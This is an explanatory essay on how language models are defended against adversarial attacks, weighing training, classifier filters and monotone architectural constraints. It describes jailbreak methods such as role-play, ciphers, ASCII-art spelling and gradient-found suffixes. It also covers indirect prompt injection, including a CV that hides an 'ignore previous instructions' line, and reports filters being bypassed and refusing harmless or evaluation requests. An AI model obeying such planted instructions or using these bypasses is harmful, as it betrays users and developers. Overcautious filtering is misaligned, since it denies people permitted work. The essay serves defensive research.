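# Architectural and training-time defences for language model robustness, and what structural constraints cost in expressive power

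## What are the three kinds of defence, and what could a structural constraint cost?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text or turns one text into another, such as a news article into a summary. Its robustness is how well it performs when somebody alters the input to make it fail. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) judged that models remained highly vulnerable to hostile prompts despite a growing number of proposed defences.

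Developers can defend a language model by training it differently, checking its inputs and outputs, or changing the network so that its structure rules some failures out. Most work has gone into training and checks. Researchers have always worried that a network structurally barred from certain behaviour will also lose computations it needs. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) tested that worry in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*. They forced parts of a small summarisation model to be monotone, which means that when the inputs to those parts increase, the outputs can increase or stay the same but never decrease.

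### Inside a transformer layer

The transformer is the standard design for large language models. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network (512 numbers in the original transformer). Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, picture each token's vector as a stream running up through a stack of layers, often 12 to 96 of them. Each layer has two main components, and each component reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. This addition is called the residual connection, and it means that a component that outputs only zeros leaves the vector unchanged.

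Attention is the component that moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores how well the other tokens match it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted mixture to the token's vector. In the sentence "The chicken did not cross the road because it was tired", attention lets the vector for "it" take in information from the vectors for "chicken" and "road".

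The feed-forward sublayer then works on one token's vector at a time. Jurafsky and Martin write it as

FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and ReLU is an activation function that replaces every negative number with zero. In the original transformer the first step widens the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and the second narrows it again. The weights can have either sign, so the sublayer can cancel a feature that attention has just added. Cooper and colleagues constrain this sublayer and leave attention alone.

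The remaining part, normalisation, subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This keeps the numbers in a range where training works.

### What attackers do

The clearest examples of attacks are on image classifiers. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and the gradient of the loss shows how to change each input number to raise the loss fastest. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute that gradient for the pixels of a photograph and use it to raise the loss with changes too small for a person to see. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots one such case for a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. A standard network scored its chosen class 10.2 points above the runner-up, and a pixel change of length about 0.07 (the square root of the summed squared changes) erased that lead. Much of the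 research on bounded sensitivity concerns attacks of this sort.

An attack on text has to swap whole tokens, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount. HotFlip uses the gradient to choose which tokens to swap. In the version that Cooper and colleagues ran, the attack finds the five positions where the gradient is largest and replaces the tokens there with ones whose vectors align best with the gradient. The attack makes the summary worse and involves no forbidden content.

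HotFlip needs a new search for every input, whereas an attacker can search once for a universal trigger, a short string of tokens that does damage when placed in front of any input. Vassilev and colleagues point out that these strings often transfer from one model to another, so an attacker can develop them on a model with public weights and then use them on a commercial model that accepts only typed queries.

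A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get output that the developer has tried to block. Some jailbreaks come from gradient search, which can find, for instance, a suffix that makes the reply begin with "Sure". Many are ordinary prose. The user asks the model to play a character without scruples, or writes the request in a cipher that the model can read but that its safety training never covered. These changes to the input are not small by any measure. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that spells a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The altered prompt means the same to a reader but has few tokens in common with the original. A defence that limits the effect of small changes has no obvious way to stop such an attack.

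Prompt injection exploits how applications join trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single prompt. The attacker can be the user (direct injection) or a third party who plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will later process (indirect injection). In indirect injection, the user is often the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and has no built-in boundary marking the line as data.

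The attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion, therefore means different things in different experiments. Cooper and colleagues count a HotFlip attack as a success when it degrades performance by more than 10 percent. In a jailbreak study, a success is a harmful answer, and in an injection study, it is a planted instruction that the model carried out. A low rate on one of these measures is weak evidence of a low rate on the others.

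### Three places to put a defence

A training-time defence changes the training data or objective but not the network's architecture. The usual example is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct answers to the training set. A filter is a separate check that blocks or alters some inputs or outputs. For example, a second model might read every prompt and reply, and end the conversation when it classifies one as harmful. An architectural defence, such as Cooper and colleagues' monotone sublayers, changes the network's structure or constrains its weights, which restricts or reshapes what the network can compute whatever data it is trained on.

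Structural defences are easy to overlook. Vassilev and colleagues list mitigations for direct prompting attacks by stage (pre-training, post-training, evaluation, deployment), and none of these mitigations changes the network's structure.

Monotonicity is one of two properties that dominate the work on structural defences. A function is monotone if raising any of its inputs never lowers the output. For example, f(x, y) = 2x + 3y is monotone, and raising x from 1 to 2 with y at 1 takes the output from 5 to 7. The function x − y is not monotone, because raising y lowers the output.

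A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For f(x) = 3x the constant is 3, so moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by 0.3. Some functions, such as x², have no such constant. Going from 10 to 11 moves the output by 21, going from 100 to 101 moves it by 201, and the change keeps growing without limit as x increases.

Neither monotonicity (being non-decreasing) nor a small Lipschitz constant implies the other. The function 1000x is monotone but extremely sensitive to its input, while −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but decreases everywhere. Monotone sublayers may make a model harder to attack in practice, but monotonicity alone does not limit how much a small change in the input can change the output.

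A developer can impose either property as a soft or a hard constraint. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) makes this distinction for monotone networks. Soft monotonicity adds a penalty to the training loss wherever the output falls as an input rises. Training can usually compute the penalty only at the samples it has, so the property tends to hold near the training data and may fail elsewhere. Hard monotonicity builds the property into the network, so no training run can violate it. The simplest way to do this is to forbid negative weights and use activation functions that never decrease. To keep the weights from going negative, the network can store a free number v for each weight and use v² in its place. If training sets v to −3, for example, the weight is 9.

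The same choice arises for sensitivity. Brau and colleagues describe a penalty that pulls each weight matrix towards a set of matrices that never magnify a change in their input. Training must trade this penalty off against the ordinary loss, so the matrix gets close to the set but isn't guaranteed to reach it. The alternative is a formula that turns any free parameters into a matrix in the set, so the bound holds at every step of training. The difference matters more for security than for most uses of machine learning, because an attacker looks for inputs unlike the training samples.

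A penalty of this kind is a training-time defence even when it targets a structural property, because only a hard constraint is architectural in the sense used here.

### Certificates

A known Lipschitz constant lets researchers compute a certificate, a proved radius around an input within which the model's decision cannot change. Suppose a classifier gives its chosen class a lead of 6 points, and a change of one unit in the input can cut that lead by at most 3 points. No change smaller than 2 units can alter the decision, so the certified radius is 2. For the CIFAR-10 photograph on which the standard network's lead vanished within 0.07, Brau and colleagues show a network of bounded sensitivity with a certified radius of about 0.24. To score a whole model, researchers fix a radius and report certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and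 with a certificate at that radius.

Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network trained on heavily distorted data may be very hard to fool and still offer no way of proving it. A linear classifier is fully certifiable, because a short formula gives the exact distance from any input to the point where the decision flips, but it is easy to fool if those distances are tiny. The lack of certificates for an adversarially trained network therefore does not show that it is weak. A small certificate also does not prove that an attack exists just outside it, because the certificate is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest attack.

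A certificate also guarantees only that the model's output is stable, not that it is correct. If the model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A chatbot that complies with a harmful request could in principle be certified to keep complying under every small rewording. Cooper and colleagues' monotone model has no certificates, and the evidence for its robustness comes from attacks they ran against it.

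### Four costs under one name

Critics usually say that structural constraints reduce expressivity. Strictly, expressivity is the set of functions a design can represent and the size of network it needs to represent them. In practice, people use "reduced expressivity" for at least four different losses, which have different remedies.

At worst, a structural constraint leaves a network unable to represent some functions with any choice of weights. Sartor and colleagues give the example of a network with non-negative weights and ReLU activations. It can represent only convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. A score that climbs steeply and then levels off is monotone, but such a network cannot produce it, no matter how large the network is or how long it is trained.

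A constraint may instead leave a function representable but require a bigger network. For monotone networks whose units act as on-off thresholds, the early proof that they can approximate every monotone function used a number of layers that grew with the number of inputs, which would be impractical for a vector of 512 numbers. A later proof, which Sartor and colleagues extend to other activations, uses four layers regardless of the number of inputs. These layer counts are enough for even the hardest function in the class, so they can be far higher than a given task needs. They can also drop when someone finds a better proof.

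A structural constraint can also reduce trainability, which is whether gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training) finds a good function among those the design can represent. Replacing ReLU with an activation that flattens out at both ends, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, restores the functions that a network loses when its weights must be non-negative, but it can make training harder. Where the activation is flat, the gradient is close to zero and the weights hardly move. Sartor and colleagues warn that with non-negative weights, a poor starting point can put many units in the flat regions from the start, which slows training badly.

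The drawback a user would notice is a lower score on the task. When summarising 200 news articles, Cooper and colleagues' monotone model scored 24.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The same model fine-tuned without the constraint scored 25.0, but the confidence intervals overlap.

A task score or training loss alone can't show whether a constraint has made the model harder to train or unable to represent some functions. Cooper and colleagues' monotone model began fine-tuning at a loss of 4.97, against 2.94 for the unconstrained one, and finished at 2.54 against 2.21. They call the remaining gap consistent with reduced expressivity, but it is equally consistent with harder training, since they report that the new parameterisation disrupted the pretrained weights and fine-tuning had to rebuild them. A better starting point or a longer run should narrow the gap if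 the problem is training, but neither will help if the model can't represent the functions it needs, in which case the design has to change.

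## Why build robustness into the network instead of training or filtering for it?

Cooper and colleagues argue that training and filtering do not work well enough, which would help justify the drawbacks of a structural constraint. They call these defences "inherently reactive" because developers use them to fix weaknesses already found, rather than to limit in advance what the model can do. A hard constraint holds for every input, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

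The history of image classifiers partly supports this argument. According to Brau and colleagues, researchers repeatedly showed that a new defence stopped the known attacks, and then stronger or better-tuned attacks weakened it. This happened to methods that clean up the input and to methods that try to detect suspicious inputs. Among defences without guarantees, adversarial training is the standard one, and its limits are the best measured.

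### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training tries to lower the loss on the worst input that an attacker could make from each training example. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where x is an image, y is its correct label, f_θ is the network with weights θ, L is the loss and E is the average over the data. The attacker picks the change δ from a set S of permitted changes so as to maximise the loss, and the developer picks the weights that make this maximum as small as possible. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, S contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

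No practical method finds the attacker's best change exactly, so the training software searches for a good one. It starts from a small random change, computes the gradient, and moves every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. It then reduces any change larger than the limit of 8 to that limit. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten such steps per image before they adjust the weights, so each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

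The search can miss the worst change. Suppose that some permitted change to a photograph would raise the loss to 5, but the ten steps find only one that raises it to 2. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss of 2, and the loss of 5 may not change. Brau and colleagues describe this as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Reducing a lower bound doesn't necessarily reduce the worst-case loss itself, so a low loss at the end of training doesn't guarantee that the network is robust. Developers can only estimate its robustness by attacking it, and a better attack may give a lower estimate.

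### How far scale takes adversarial training on images

The best networks classify almost all of CIFAR-10's unaltered photographs correctly, but the record under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, was 71 percent when Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether bigger networks and more data would close the gap. They trained a network on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and reached 74 percent.

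They also trained many smaller networks and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it reads

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants (E here is a number, not an average). As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. Translated into accuracy, that floor corresponds to a plateau near 90 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, even with unlimited training images.

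That is roughly a billion times the computation used for their record network. A forecast that extrapolates this far could be off by a large factor, but scale alone would still be impractical.

Perfect accuracy is the wrong target. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy also levels off near 90 percent. In about a tenth of attacked images, the permitted alteration had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one picture labelled "horse".

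Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures. This supports work on network design, but not structural constraints in particular. The architectural improvement they cite is a modified version of the usual network. It was still adversarially trained, and it raised the record from 70.69 to 71.07 percent.

### Training language models on attacks

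An attacker targeting a language model has to search over whole tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token suffixes, so the inner maximum is even harder to approximate than for images.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured what adversarial training achieves under these conditions. They adversarially trained open models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (learned weights). Most of the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam or a film review is positive, because a successful attack is easy to define there as one that changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The main attack was GCG, which uses gradients to search for a harmful suffix. In each round of training, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples,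 added these to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data.

In these experiments, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. The training took additional computation, but accuracy on clean data usually held steady or improved.

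Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. Before adversarial training, the GCG attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model on film reviews almost every time and against the largest less than 20 percent of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with about 124 million. Adversarial training made the effect of size more consistent. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each example took more computation to process.

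Howe and colleagues then compared how fast each side gains from extra computation. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling its own, so an attacker who also doubled its computation would succeed more often than before. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continued. The trend comes from models that are small by late-2026 standards and were tested mostly on classification, so it is weak evidence about whether today's chatbots have reached that point.

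Developers can also avoid searching over tokens by letting the simulated attacker directly change the token vectors or the hidden states, which are the vectors inside the network after one or more layers. These vectors have continuous values, so gradient steps work as they do on pixels. But a changed vector may not correspond to any text a user could type. Training may then target impossible inputs, and robustness to them may not carry over to real prompts. Howe and colleagues note that such methods find adversarial examples with less computation than GCG and think they might shift the balance towards the defender, but leave testing this to future work.

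Both forms of adversarial training have another weakness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that adversarial training can overfit, leaving the model good at resisting the kinds of attack it trained on but weak against others.

### Filters in production

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not get from the model. One rule might permit explanations of school chemistry while another forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model use the list to generate thousands of permitted and forbidden examples, then trained two classifiers on them, one to check the user's prompt and one to score the reply token by token so that it could stop a harmful answer partway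 through.

With these classifiers, the system refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14 percent without them. The classifiers also made the system refuse an extra 0.38 percent of real user traffic and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sharply reduces the computation needed for filtering. It replaces the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. A first classifier, which needs less computation, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. In the final version, this first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model has already computed in its own layers. For one mid-sized open model, the paper estimates that such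 a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. The probe reads the network's internal state but doesn't change what the network computes, so it is still a filter and not an architectural defence.

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious bypass if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

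| System | Computing cost relative to older design | Serious bypasses | Testers' queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate prompt and reply checks | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the older design added 23.7 percent to inference compute, as Sharma and colleagues reported, the final version adds less than 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the earlier paper, but their own figure for the older design is 0.073 percent, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests.

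The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious bypass in 198,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the older design's rate. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

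In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a broader set of classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That upper bound is far above 0.05 percent of queries, but the figures aren't directly comparable because they use different units and the newer classifiers block many more topics.

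According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said its customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. The filters also hindered independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, describes several organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

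### When the attacker knows the defence

Low attack success rates mean little if the attacks were not aimed at the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence in use, to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues judged none of the 12 robust, including three that involved fine-tuning the model on examples of attacks.

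They assume an attacker who knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power, because they want to learn whether a defence can fail, not how much trouble it causes an ordinary user. They also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, whose attacks succeeded in every scenario they tried, including those where a fixed list of old attacks had failed completely.

Later work has mostly agreed. *EvalSafetyGap* found that weakness under adaptive testing recurs across types of defence, but warned against ranking the defences because researchers had tested them with different budgets and levels of access. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that a filter's measured benefit depended on what text the filter received during scoring, a problem that a stronger attack would not expose. With the attack, prompts, defence and judge all held fixed, the benefit could be significant in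 three of four test conditions or in none.

A defence may be able to withstand an informed attacker without any change to the network, at least when it controls actions and doesn't have to judge text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence that sits outside the model and restricts the actions an AI agent can take. Attacks succeeded 4.2 percent of the time before they were adapted and 2.6 percent after. The sample was small (n = 3), and other researchers have found that this defence can block legitimate actions in realistic tasks.

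Filters have also become harder to beat, though they can still be beaten. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined. But for biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of these findings, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which may remove part of that gain.

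None of this shows that an architectural defence would do better. If the defence has a certificate, that also covers adaptive attacks within its radius. An architectural defence without one, such as the monotone language model, needs the same testing as any other defence.

### Is "reactive" a fair description?

Cooper and colleagues complain that developers respond only after an attack appears, and that the response protects only against similar attacks.

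A developer can also repair a filter faster than a structural constraint, because the filter can be retrained without changing the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such repair. Within days of the model's release on 9 June, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity filter. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. A flaw in a structural constraint would be harder to repair because the constraint shapes the weights throughout the network. Changing it would require at least another round of fine-tuning, and the developer would then have to retest everything the model does.

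Even so, users lost access to the model from 12 June until 1 July. The government had responded to the report with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. According to Anthropic, the bypass itself did little damage because much weaker models could find the same software flaws. An attacker with a more serious bypass might have done real harm before the patch arrived. Updating works best when the defender finds most weaknesses before attackers do and can tolerate missing a few.

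Updates can also relax a filter that is too strict. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, it retrained the classifier with rewritten rules that allow more harmless uses, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Axios reported that some users could also expect roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

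The biology case raises a deeper problem for architectural defences, because whether a request is harmful often depends on who is asking and why. Anthropic points out that the makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the scientists who developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, isolated toxic components of snake venom. A layer can enforce a relation between numbers, such as monotonicity or a bound on sensitivity, but when the same instructions could serve a laboratory or a poisoner, no such relation can tell the two uses apart.

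Even for images, the distance between two inputs only approximates how much their meaning differs. The CIFAR-10 attacks were supposed to leave each picture's content unchanged, but people disagreed with the original label on about a tenth of the altered images. A network that gave the same answer to every image within the permitted range would be wrong about those pictures.

Cooper and colleagues try to build meaning into the structure by fixing directions in the model's internal space that represent "stronger" content. They propose learning these directions from ordered pairs of prompts or borrowing them from other classifiers. The constraint would then hold exactly, but what it protects would still depend on the examples someone chose, as it does with a filter. A structural defence can rule out a type of numerical behaviour in advance, but it can't be used to determine in advance which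 requests are dangerous.

The complaint about coverage is partly right. Howe and colleagues found that models of every size trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix differently. When they moved the hostile text from the end of the prompt to a point 90 percent of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted hostile text at the start of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues' filter also stopped most jailbreaks that it had not trained on. Training therefore protects against more than the attacks it includes, but the protection weakens as attacks become less familiar, and an adaptive attacker has good reason to look for unfamiliar ones.

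A structural constraint could help most against those unfamiliar attacks, if they depend on the behaviour it rules out. It could also be used alongside the other defences. Cunningham and colleagues got their lowest attack success rate by combining the probe with a small separate classifier. Their results matched less often than those of two separate classifiers, so each caught attacks that the other missed. A constrained network behind a filter would likewise add protection if it withstood attacks that got past the filter.

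## How is a monotone language model built?

Cooper and colleagues started from T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters. Its six-layer encoder reads an article, and its six-layer decoder writes the summary one token at a time. They replaced all twelve feed-forward sublayers, which held about 40 percent of the parameters, with versions that cannot reverse a chosen ordering of hidden states.

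### Why order should matter

Some changes to a text should push a model in only one direction. More supporting evidence shouldn't weaken a conclusion, and an added safety instruction shouldn't make an answer less cautious. For example, Cooper and colleagues compare "The medication has side effects" with "The medication has severe side effects and requires medical supervision". The second sentence contains the first claim and adds to it, so they want the model's internal representation of the second to be at least as strong as that of the first.

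An ordinary feed-forward sublayer can violate monotonicity because its negative weights let one feature cancel another. Cooper and colleagues think that such cancellation, when the text contains no "not" or "except", is a major cause of brittle behaviour, though they don't measure it directly. They let attention introduce negation and exceptions, because it links words to each other, and stop the feed-forward sublayers from reversing anything afterwards.

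The idea of a monotone language model comes from monotone Boolean circuits, which contain AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. In such a circuit, switching an input from false to true can never switch the output from true to false. A designer who needs "not raining" has to supply it as a separate input. The analogy is loose, because a circuit receives its negated inputs once, at the start, whereas a transformer's attention can introduce a new reversal in every layer.

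Control engineers use monotonicity because it makes very large systems, such as power grids, much easier to analyse. If a higher starting state always leads to higher later states, engineers can work out what happens from the highest and lowest starting states, and know that the results for all starting states in between will fall within that range.

### Semantic axes

To compare the strength of two hidden states, Cooper and colleagues choose p directions in the model's internal space and stack them as the rows of a matrix A. Multiplying a hidden state h by A gives p numbers, called its semantic coordinates. A state h′ is at least as strong as h, written h ⪯ h′, if every coordinate of Ah′ is at least as large as the matching coordinate of Ah.

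A developer can train linear probes on ordered pairs of prompts and use each probe's weights as a row of A, or take the rows from existing classifiers. A then stays fixed while the model trains. Mathematically, A can also be the identity matrix, which makes each of T5-small's 512 raw numbers its own axis, but those axes aren't chosen for their meaning. Cooper and colleagues don't report which A they used in their experiments or how many axes it had.

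For example, suppose each hidden state has three numbers and A has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The first coordinate is the sum of the first and third numbers, and the second coordinate is the middle number. The state h = (1, 0, 1) has coordinates (2, 0), and h′ = (2, 1, 1) has coordinates (3, 1), so h′ is stronger on both axes. The state (0, 0, 2) also has coordinates (2, 0), so it ties with h. The state (4, −1, 0) has coordinates (4, −1), which is higher than h on the first axis and lower on the second, so neither state is stronger.

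With many axes, most pairs are like that last one, with one point higher on some axes and lower on others. If an edit to the text were equally likely to raise or lower each of ten coordinates, independently, about one edit in 512 would move them all the same way. The guarantee covers only edits of that kind, which an attacker has no reason to choose.

### The update and its proof

The new sublayer computes

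F(h) = h + A†g(Ah)

First, A turns the hidden state h into semantic coordinates. A small feed-forward network g then computes how much to add to each coordinate, the matrix A† turns those amounts into a change to the full vector, and the sublayer adds that change to h. A† is a right inverse of A, meaning AA† is the identity matrix, so turning coordinates into a vector with A† and then applying A gives the same coordinates back. A† exists as long as no axis is a linear combination of the others.

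Suppose that g is monotone and that Ah ≤ Ah′ in every coordinate. Then:

1. g(Ah) ≤ g(Ah′), because g is monotone.
2. Ah + g(Ah) ≤ Ah′ + g(Ah′), from adding the two inequalities.
3. AF(h) ≤ AF(h′), because AA† is the identity and so AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah).

A network g is monotone if its weights are non-negative and its activation function never decreases, because each step then preserves the order.

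In the example, g multiplies the coordinates by a matrix W with rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4). The table also shows the result when the second row is (−2, 0) instead.

| State and weights | Coordinates before | Added by g | Coordinates after |
|---|---|---|---|
| h, non-negative W | (2, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (3, 0.2) |
| h′, non-negative W | (3, 1) | (1.7, 0.7) | (4.7, 1.7) |
| h, negative entry in W | (2, 0) | (1, −4) | (3, −4) |
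| h′, negative entry in W | (3, 1) | (1.7, −6) | (4.7, −5) |

With non-negative weights, h′ remains higher on both axes. The negative entry makes h′ lower on the second axis, because its higher first coordinate now reduces the second.

The engineers' shortcut also works here. Any state with coordinates between (2, 0) and (3, 1) must come out of the non-negative sublayer between (3, 0.2) and (4.7, 1.7). However, the gap between the two bounding states has grown from 1 to 1.7 on the first axis and from 1 to 1.5 on the second. When one state is stronger than another, this form of update keeps it stronger and can never shrink the gap between them, because g adds at least as much to the stronger state.

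Besides requiring monotonicity, the design lets the sublayer read h only through its semantic coordinates and change it in only p directions. With ten axes, the sublayer would receive ten numbers as input, where the original received 512. This narrow channel might reduce the model's accuracy even if g could have weights of either sign.

### Keeping the weights positive

Squaring a stored number v is one way to keep a weight from going negative. Cooper and colleagues instead use

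softplus(v) = log(1 + eᵛ)

For v = −5 this gives a weight of about 0.007, for 0 about 0.69 and for 5 about 5.007.

With positive weights, the developer has to decide which way each axis points. Cooper and colleagues want to ensure that a more severe situation never produces a more permissive response. If one axis measured severity and another measured permissiveness, a rise in severity could raise permissiveness under a monotone g but never lower it. The second axis therefore has to measure restrictiveness.

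At the start of training, the stored numbers are strongly negative and the offsets are zero, so g adds almost nothing and F(h) is close to h. Positive weights need to start much smaller than ordinary ones because they can't cancel each other. If g has 2,048 hidden units that each output 0.5, even weights of 0.0067 give a sum of about 6.9.

Starting the new sublayers near zero keeps them from making large arbitrary changes to the network. But because they do almost nothing at first, they don't reproduce the pretrained sublayers they replace, which probably accounts for much of the monotone model's high initial loss.

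### What attention can reverse

The proof covers only the feed-forward sublayer. Attention multiplies the tokens' vectors by a learned value matrix before mixing them, and Cooper and colleagues let that matrix have negative entries.

The effect appears in the next layer of the example. After the non-negative sublayer, the full vectors are F(h) = (1.5, 0.2, 1.5) and F(h′) = (2.85, 1.7, 1.85). In this example, the text has a single token, which gives all its attention to itself, and the value matrix multiplies the middle number by −2 and everything else by zero. Attention therefore adds −0.4 to the middle number of the first vector and −3.4 to that of the second. The semantic coordinates become (3, −0.2) and (4.7, −1.7), so the state that was stronger on the second axis is now weaker there.

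A non-negative value matrix wouldn't be enough to make attention monotone, because the attention weights also change with the input. Suppose a token attends equally to values of 1 and 5, for an average of 3. If the first value rises to 2 and its attention weight rises to 90 percent, the average falls to 2.3.

Cooper and colleagues want attention to have this freedom because negation is supposed to enter the model through it. Studies of ordinary models partly support this view. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traced negation by activation patching, which copies internal values from a run on one sentence into a run on another to see which ones matter. A few attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) had the largest effects, which peaked around layers four and five. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, attention in the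 early and middle layers carries information about "not" to the word it negates.

*How Language Models Process Negation* concludes that adding "not" to the negated word can't by itself explain how models understand the phrase. Models both suppress the word's original meaning and construct a new one, and construction contributes more. A monotone sublayer could help with construction, for instance by raising an "unsafe" coordinate when the "not" and "safe" coordinates are both high. But it could not lower the "safe" coordinate in response to a rise in "not", so attention would have to do the suppressing.

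### Normalisation

Normalisation can also disturb the order, even when the text contains no negation to justify the change. T5 rescales each vector before it enters a sublayer. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) describes a common method, which divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average of its squared numbers). For h = (1, 0, 1) the divisor is about 0.82, and for h′ = (2, 1, 1) it is about 1.41. The semantic coordinates become (2.45, 0) for h and (2.12, 0.71) for h′, so the stronger state, h′, is now below h on the first axis.

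Normalisation affects even the guarantee for a single sublayer. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, the feed-forward network takes the normalised vector as input, but the residual connection adds the network's output to the original vector. Cooper and colleagues' proof uses the same h for both. Suppose that g adds five times the first normalised coordinate to the first original coordinate. Then the first coordinate goes from 2 to about 14.2 for h, but from 3 to only about 13.6 for h′, so their order reverses even though no weight is negative.

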